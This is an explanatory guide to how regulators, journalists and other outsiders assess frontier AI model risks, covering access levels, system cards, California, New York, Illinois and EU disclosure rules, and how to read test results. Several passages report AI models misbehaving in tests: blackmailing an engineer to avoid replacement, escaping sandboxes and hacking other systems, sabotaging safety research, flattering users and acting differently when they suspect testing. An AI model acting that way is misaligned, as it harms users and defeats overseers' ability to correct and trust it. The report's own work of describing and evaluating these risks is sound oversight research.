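# Assessing the Risks of Foundation Models from Outside the Companies That Build Them

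## What outsiders can see of a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name because such a model is unfinished in itself and serves as the base for other products. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, ran inside the chatbot ChatGPT and in many applications that other companies built on it. Most of the training needs no human labelling, because the model learns by predicting words that the developer has hidden in an enormous body of text.

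Bommasani and colleagues gave two reasons why foundation models are risky to build on. First, the models can develop abilities that nobody planned. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a written description alone, though its developer had neither trained it for that nor expected it. Second, every product built on a model inherits the model's defects.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, called frontier models. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a companion to its AI Act, explained on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 providers. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a list of voluntary safety steps at a meeting with President Trump, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Chinese companies such as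 DeepSeek and Alibaba also develop foundation models.

Everyone except the companies that build foundation models judges them from outside, including regulators, journalists, hospitals buying software and governments planning their cyber defences. Governments already pool such judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the nations at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned, synthesises the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts.

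A developer's staff know its model best, but outsiders have reason not to rely on its word alone, because the staff want to release the model and they choose most of the tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it ran most of its evaluations of the model in-house. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, warned that developers could pick the evaluations that suited them. Outside testers invited by a developer are not fully independent either, because they rely on it for access and time.

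How developers present their findings also affects what outsiders notice. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares several developers' safety documents. Deep in Anthropic's document, the Simula researchers found a result from the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic had published the number, but under a reassuring headline. The researchers saw similar habits at OpenAI and rated Anthropic as the more open company on some points. A careful outsider could find the result because Anthropic had published it, which is a reason to read these documents closely rather than rely on their summaries.

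### Five questions about one model

Asking whether a model is dangerous runs several questions together. It helps to pull them apart:

1. Capability: what can the model do when someone works hard to get its best performance?
2. Tendency: what does it actually do, given the opportunity?
3. Safeguards: how well do refusals, filters and access rules prevent misuse?
4. Exposure: who uses the model, how many of them, with what tools and for what?
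5. Harm: what damage follows that would not have happened anyway?

A model's capability and its tendency to misbehave can move in opposite directions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives figures for both in a model Anthropic released in November 2026. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that it roughly doubled the bug-finding results of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model was therefore much better at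 finding security holes but much less inclined to break out of its test environment, and a single verdict of "more dangerous" or "less dangerous" would leave out one of those changes.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Outsiders cannot tell from this figure whether the filters have stopped catching harmless requests or started missing harmful ones, and they have only Anthropic's word that the safeguards are as robust as before.

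Two equally capable models can differ in exposure, so a capability score alone is a poor measure of risk in the world. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may do less damage than a weaker one that anybody can download and alter. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which compares eight release documents, describes a case where the developer itself distinguished capability from risk. Meta reported that its model Muse Spark had probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards, but judged the remaining risk acceptable once they were in place, so quoting either finding alone would be misleading.

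Of the five questions, outsiders can best answer the one about capability. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that most public knowledge of foundation models came from papers, demonstrations and leaderboards, while companies governed actual deployment through proprietary practices and private data. One sound demonstration proves that a model can do something, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. As Samadi notes, OpenAI warned that its own tests of the model o1 gave a lower bound on capability, and that further prompting or longer runs could reveal more.

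Tendency is harder to measure. Outsiders can set up scenarios and count what happens, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic found that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being tested than those from any other recent Claude model, and acknowledges that this makes the two models' real-world behaviour harder to predict. Outsiders can show that a safeguard is weak by getting past it, but a failed attempt does not prove that it is strong. Exposure is mostly invisible to them because the usage logs belong to the developer. Harm appears in public sources such as incident reports and police statistics, but it is seldom clear which harms a particular model caused.

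### Four levels of access

How much an assessor can learn depends on what the developer has made available. Access has four broad levels, each letting assessors examine something the level below does not.

An assessor with access only to documents can't examine the model and must rely on the developer's published account of it. Sometimes there is no alternative. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had grown so much, then published a long safety document about it in April 2026. Without that document, the public would have known little about the model's test results or why Anthropic held it back.

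Black-box access lets an assessor send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but nothing more. Anyone who can use a released product has it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides direct evidence about the actual system. For example, an assessor can check a published claim by testing it on the model.

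A released product, however, includes safeguards as well as the model, and these can affect test results. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Fable's hacking skill without noticing the switch would partly be grading Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users about such switches when it launched Fable 5, but the Simula researchers also found in that model's documentation a safeguard that lowered performance on some advanced tasks without users being told. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails on a public product can hide a model's full capability, and that query limits can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

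Open weights remove both obstacles. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. An assessor can then test what the model does with its safeguards removed. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, which can override built-in safety features. Charnock and colleagues say fine-tuning can give a more reliable upper bound on capability and is especially valuable where users can make the same changes. The assessor can also study the model's internal workings and rerun a test a year later on exactly the same model, which a company's online product seldom allows.

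A developer grants deep access when it lets selected people use unreleased models, examine training data and internal documents, and talk to staff. This access reveals what the developer has not released. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, pointed out that this estimate concerned an internal model from a later line than Mythos 5.2. Prompting the public product could not have revealed this speedup. Deep access can also include fuller versions of public documents. Anthropic cut text from the public edition of a 2026 risk report because it might help people misuse the model or would expose commercial secrets, and promised to show the missing passages to some external reviewers.

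This ladder is a simplification. A company may publish a model's weights with hardly any documentation, and an invited evaluator may interview staff but get no weights. Charnock and colleagues have proposed a more formal scheme for invited evaluators, which separates access to the model from information and time. Most outside evaluation stays near the bottom of the ladder. Black-box access is typical even of third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) object to relying on such access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

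### From model card to system card

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones that list an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. It would explain why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what people should use it for. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and the same caution applies to every document of this kind.

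The model card is the companion document for trained models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018, presented in January 2019) responds to a failure in commercial face-recognition systems, which worked badly for darker-skinned women without anyone outside the companies knowing until the people affected complained. The paper proposes a record of one to two pages in nine sections, from intended use to caveats, with test results broken down by group. It includes example cards for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. It notes that the information for the section on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice".

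Model cards spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them. But a product usually contains more than one model. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, February 2022) proposed a "system card" that would describe the parts and how they interact. Meta, where the researchers worked, tried it on the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed, as described in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022).

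Frontier developers still use the name, but their cards serve a different purpose. Samadi credits OpenAI's card for GPT-4 with helping to establish the current form, in which the developer reports safety tests and safeguards and justifies the decision to release. The cards have also grown longer: Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages, and its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319, by the count in the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The later card is about 160 times as long as the upper limit Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI (2026) amended its card for GPT-6 Astra twice in the month of release, so anyone citing a card should note the version.

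Longer cards still do not disclose everything. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) notes that Anthropic left out Mythos 5's number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods. The later card for Fable 5.1 is over 200 pages long but describes the training data and process in less than one page. Mitchell and colleagues expected this section to be hard to fill, and it is still the thinnest.

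### An example: does a new model make cyberattacks easier?

To find out whether a newly released model makes cyberattacks easier, a ministry would have to compare what attackers can do with it to what they could already do using older models, ordinary hacking tools and their own skill. The difference is called uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

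To assess capability, the ministry can start with the developer's own statements. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such an admission is more credible than a reassurance because it runs against the company's commercial interest, though it also advertises a powerful product. Benchmark scores and outsiders' own tests of the released model also provide evidence of capability. Tests of whether the model attacks systems that nobody asked it to attack would provide evidence of its tendencies.

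Outsiders can read reports of attempts to break a model's safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks the model across many requests (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). Release terms give a partial view of exposure. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers and then to a defensive programme, which shows who may use the functions but not what those users do with them.

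Evidence of harm would come from incident records, insurers' claims and counts of newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that disclosed vulnerabilities had risen from about 6,500 a year to over 48,000 in ten years, mostly before AI played much part. A rise after the release would therefore prove little by itself. A disclosed vulnerability is also not an attack. Mozilla uses the Mythos models to find vulnerabilities in Firefox and fix them, and such work can raise the count while making the software safer.

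## What developers publish and what the law requires

An assessor should start by collecting what the developer has already published about the model. Seven kinds of document are useful, especially when read together. A safety framework sets the level of capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The model card reports whether a model reached that level, and a risk report explains why the developer considers the remaining danger acceptable. California and the European Union now require some of these documents, and New York and Illinois will start requiring some in 2027.

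| Document | What it contains | Where to find it | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Intended uses, test results, safeguards and, for frontier models, the case for release | Release announcement or safety pages; for open-weight models, the download page | California requires the main points; the EU sometimes requires a summary |
| Safety framework | Levels of capability or risk and the safeguards tied to them, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety or policy pages | California requires it from large developers |
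| Risk report | The developer's case that current risks are acceptable, sometimes covering unreleased models | Safety pages, not always alongside a release | Full publication is voluntary; regulators receive similar documents |
| Behaviour specification | Principles for the model, whose instructions come first and what it should refuse, as in OpenAI's Model Spec | Its own web page | Voluntary, though the EU regulator may receive it |
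| Training-data summary | Kinds and sources of data | Legal or transparency pages | California and the EU require it |
| Usage policy | What users may not do with the model | Terms of service | California requires the general restrictions |
| Incident notice | What went wrong, the model's part in it and the response | Company blogs, amended cards, news reports | Public notice is voluntary; regulators receive reports of serious cases |

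A dated copy of each document is worth saving. Under California law, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone who kept the old version can see which promise changed and judge the developer's reason for changing it.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

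*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text archived by AGORA, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. Both large and smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

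Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can comply without publishing its prompts, the number of attempts or the raw scores. The required assessments also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Such harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes harms such as discrimination and damage to users' mental health.

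Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregated form.

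Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. That gives a card somewhat more weight than ordinary publicity, but the maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

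The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law did not cover the 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Assessors therefore can't assume that a year with no incidents in the state's figures had no serious incidents.

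Opinions differ on whether such a limited law is enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law as a possible common model for other states, but argues that it should be judged by the value of the information it produces. California has since begun to address verification. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting up a framework for independent AI audits and another creating a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

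Training data falls under a separate California law, AB 2013, also in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation about the training data for any generative AI system released since January 2022 and made available to Californians, according to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it applies to many more developers than SB 53, and everything it requires must be published. But it requires only a high-level summary, so developers can be quite vague.

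### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. It sets the same computing threshold, requires the same two public documents and allows redactions on the same grounds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, but its disclosure rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Until then, an assessor can't cite a missing report as a breach of New York law.

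The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in some respects. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and must report a critical incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement of ownership. Incident reports and assessments of internal use stay confidential, and the first aggregated public report is due in 2028. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each.

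Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor don't start until 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may read the full versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking.

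Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the state agency gets only the redacted version. Outsiders will learn from the audit whether a company has followed its own rules and the law, but not whether its models are safe, because a company with weak rules could pass.

Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make releases easier to compare. California and New York do not require this, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. None of the three laws gives the public a way to check whether a redaction was justified. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate would assign that check to an outside verifier.

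### The European Union

The EU's AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Its rules for providers of these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (SCL, 2025). Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Act still binds companies that have not signed, and they must show compliance in other ways.

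Every provider must publish a summary of its training data that meets the minimum set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* explains that providers list public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and describe how they removed illegal content. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. To protect trade secrets, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, which limits what outsiders can check with it.

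More technical documentation goes to the Commission's AI Office on request and, in part, to companies building products on the model. The Code only encourages providers to consider publishing this documentation (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025).

For the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the gap between the public and the regulator is much wider. A signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts such a model on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) permits no redactions in that report except those required by national security law. The report contains:

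- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods and the elicitation;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

An outside assessor would want nearly all of this, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A Commission official and a journalist may therefore reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model.

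The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach counts even if no one is injured. A developer could therefore have to report a break-in by an AI agent under the Code even if California's law does not cover it, though outsiders would not necessarily learn of the incident.

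### When a card is late or missing

In 2025, developers released three prominent models without a model or system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new models, though some argued that the promise set no deadline. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July and published one in August.

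All three developers have since published cards for major models. In November 2025, Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on the model under its safety framework, and xAI published a card for Grok 4.1. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Since January 2026, California law has required a transparency report for every newly released model above its computing threshold.

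If a card seems to be missing today, the assessor should first check whether the developer had to publish one. The model may fall below the computing-power threshold, or be a minor update that an earlier card covers. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model meets the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when reviewing the definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

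A missing card means that the public cannot check the developer's safety claims, and it reflects poorly on the developer's practices. It does not prove that nobody tested the model or that the tests went badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor expects one model in ten to produce troubling test results, and expects developers to publish late after 40% of troubling results and 20% of good ones. Out of 100 models, 22 would have late cards, 4 with troubling results and 18 with good ones. A late card would therefore raise the assessor's estimate of the chance of troubling results from 10% to about 18%. Most late cards would still belong to models that tested well, even though late publication is twice as likely after troubling results. A late card is a reason to test the released model more closely.

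### Reasons for disclosing and for withholding

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out the main argument for disclosure laws. Rules written too early may lock in methods that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. To address both risks, California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose their evidence and gives officials powers to check it. The report acknowledges that California still needs stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, so they bring useful expertise but are not distant critics.

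Disclosure can also expose mistakes. Transformer gives the example of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a problem OpenAI's tests missed. Outsiders might have missed it too, but they could have seen from a full list of the tests that none measured flattery.

The most serious reason for withholding details is that some, such as a working exploit or a model's instructions for improving a pathogen, could help an attacker. Publishing a score, a pass mark or the number of attempts seldom carries this risk. Even dangerous findings need to reach some people, and Transformer argues that a developer whose model can explain new routes to biological weapons should tell biosecurity experts and officials immediately. A reader commented on the article that calls for transparency had become a mantra, and that the hard part was sharing evaluations without leaking them to rivals or hostile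 states. Illinois's audits are one possible answer, since the auditor can read the full documents without taking them away.

Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a model's architecture or the exact mix of its training data, which a competitor could copy, but a poor reason to withhold the result of a safety test. Elicitation methods, which are used to get the best performance from a model, are a harder case because they may be commercially valuable, yet outsiders need to know them to interpret the score. SB 53 lets the developer make the first decision about what to redact. The assessor can read the stated justification for each redaction and consider whether the missing passage could change the conclusion.

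Cost is a weak excuse for a company with revenue above $500 million not to publish results, at least from tests it has already run. Transformer notes that uplift studies are expensive, and frequent releases add to the work. But California requires new reports only for new or substantially modified models, and the EU Code lets small companies give less detail. Cost might explain why a start-up's model card has little detail, but it does not explain Google's delay.

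Developers that publish worrying test results also attract bad press, which competitors can avoid by not running such tests. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs in which the replacement shared the model's values, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice besides blackmail and accepting replacement, but that detail was easily lost in headlines about a blackmailing AI.

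This incentive is real, but it has not stopped Anthropic from publishing longer cards over time. The laws weaken the incentive only a little, because a developer can satisfy them with summaries that leave such a test out. Assessors and journalists can make disclosure somewhat less damaging to developers by describing the set-up whenever they quote a result and by not treating an unreported result as a good one.

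### Models that stay inside the company

A company's most capable model may have no public card because the company has not released it. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. A company can therefore use a new model in its own research for months without publishing a report on it. Its safety framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, but the company sends its assessments of those risks to the state in confidence.

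The EU Code also makes the Model Report due when a model goes on the market. The report must outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, but the public may never see that part. Outsiders depend on voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's risk reports or METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A published model card may not include how long the company had already been using the model, so this is worth checking.

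*Trust but Verify* lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California has yet to address. Such research could run largely on unreleased models, and developers have to publish the least about those models.

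## How to read a model card as evidence

A frontier model card can contain hundreds of test results, and most of them have little bearing on whether the model is safe to release. It is easier to start from a conclusion about safety and work backwards to the evidence. For each conclusion that matters, the assessor should write down four things:

1. the claim, in the developer's exact words, since "does not cross the threshold" is stronger than "probably does not";
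2. the test or tests that the claim rests on;
3. the result that would have led the developer to conclude the opposite;
4. the reasoning that connects the result to the claim.

Developers often don't say in a model card what result would have changed their conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three of the most detailed cards of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three developers stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion about chemical and biological risk wrong. If no score could have changed the conclusion, the test is not evidence for it. The developer also needs to set the pass mark before seeing the score, because otherwise it can always pick one that the model passes.

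The reasoning usually includes an assumption about the world outside the test. A model's low score on questions about laboratory technique is reassuring only if poor technique is what stops would-be attackers. A biologist or a police officer may be better placed to judge that than an AI researcher.

### Details that can change a result

Developers test a model while they are still training it, so the version they test may be weaker than the one they release. They also build "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would otherwise count as a wrong answer. But removing refusals can damage a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI card in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two tests. Labels can also be wrong. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card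 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures labeled "Mythos" that should have been labeled "Fable".

The meaning of a low score depends largely on how hard the developer worked on elicitation. The developer should describe its prompts, the tools it gave the model, any extra training for the test, and whether it counted the best of several answers. It should also state the limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The phrase "custom fine-tuning" is of little use unless the developer also describes the data and methods. None of the three cards that Reed and colleagues read gave full details.

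Even a test's answer format can hide progress between models. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. For its model card, OpenAI had o3 pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

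A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, and Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. One comparison was inexact because the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT. Human scores also depend on who the people were, how long they had and whether they had a reason to try hard, so these details are worth checking.

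How far to trust a small difference in scores depends on the number of questions and attempts. One of Anthropic's private tests for Claude 4 had 33 questions about biological weapons, so a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Small changes in the test software can also affect scores. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT in 2026, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Developers should report the best run as well as the average, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

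The last things to check are who ran the test and what is missing. The quickest way to find omissions is to look for tests that were in the previous card but not in this one. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. Both explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic gave them openly, but a test that disappears without explanation deserves more suspicion.

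### How much a pass should reassure

An example with invented numbers shows why elicitation matters so much. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model would give attackers serious uplift. Suppose also that a harmless model passes the developer's test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model passes 40% of the time because the elicitation is weak.

Out of 1,000 such models, 700 would be harmless and 665 of those would pass. The other 300 would be dangerous and 120 of them would pass. That makes 785 passes, of which 120, or about 15%, belong to dangerous models. If better elicitation cut the share of dangerous models that pass to 10%, only 30 would get through, and a pass would leave a risk of 30 in 695, or about 4%. With *m* as the share of dangerous models that the test misses, the formula is:

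P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.30 × *m*) ÷ (0.30 × *m* + 0.70 × 0.95)

The same "passed" result therefore halves the estimated risk in one case and cuts it to about a seventh in the other. Developers don't publish *m*, and they may not know it. The assessor has to choose a plausible range for *m* from the description of the elicitation, and should report the risk estimate at both ends.

A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. If two tests each miss 40% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons, passing both brings the risk down to about 7%. If both miss the same models, because the developer used the same poor prompts for both, the risk stays at about 15%. Passing many tests that share a flaw can therefore provide little more evidence than passing one.

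### Two arguments for releasing a model

When a developer says a severe risk is low, it usually argues either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the model may have it but the safeguards are good enough. The two arguments need different evidence, and a developer may use one for biology and the other for hacking in the same model card.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three common ways to support the claim that a model lacks an ability. The method that takes the fewest resources is to show that the new model is no more capable than an older one already judged safe, which works only if that judgement was sound. The developer can also test for a specific skill that experts consider an obstacle to attackers, such as laboratory technique. The most direct method, which also takes the most resources, is to simulate much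 of an attack with and without the model and measure how much further people get with its help.

All three depend on strong elicitation, because the developer has to show that the model failed for lack of ability. Easy tests are the most useful for showing this. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) observed that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is hard to interpret. As models improve, developers run out of easy tests that their models fail.

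They then tend to move to the second argument. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic training make weapons. OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the forthcoming Astra model. Once OpenAI had placed the model at its Critical level, the case for release had to rest on safeguards.

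To judge that argument, the assessor needs to know how skilled the people who attacked the safeguards were, how long they had and what they achieved. The assessor also needs to know which users are exempt from the filters, how quickly the company notices and closes a breach, and how well the weights are protected against theft. More capability tests do not help with this. The evidence about the safeguards also goes out of date whenever the company adjusts a filter. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

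Mixing the two arguments causes errors. For example, a low score from a model tested with its filters on is evidence about the filters, not about what the model can do without them.

### A worked reading: Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

Anthropic uses both arguments in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It treats the model as able to give people with basic scientific training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. It relies on filters, access controls and monitoring to keep that risk "low, but still not negligible". For novel weapons, a level it calls CB-2, it argues that the model lacks the ability: "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." In the card's opening summary, Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain of this judgement.

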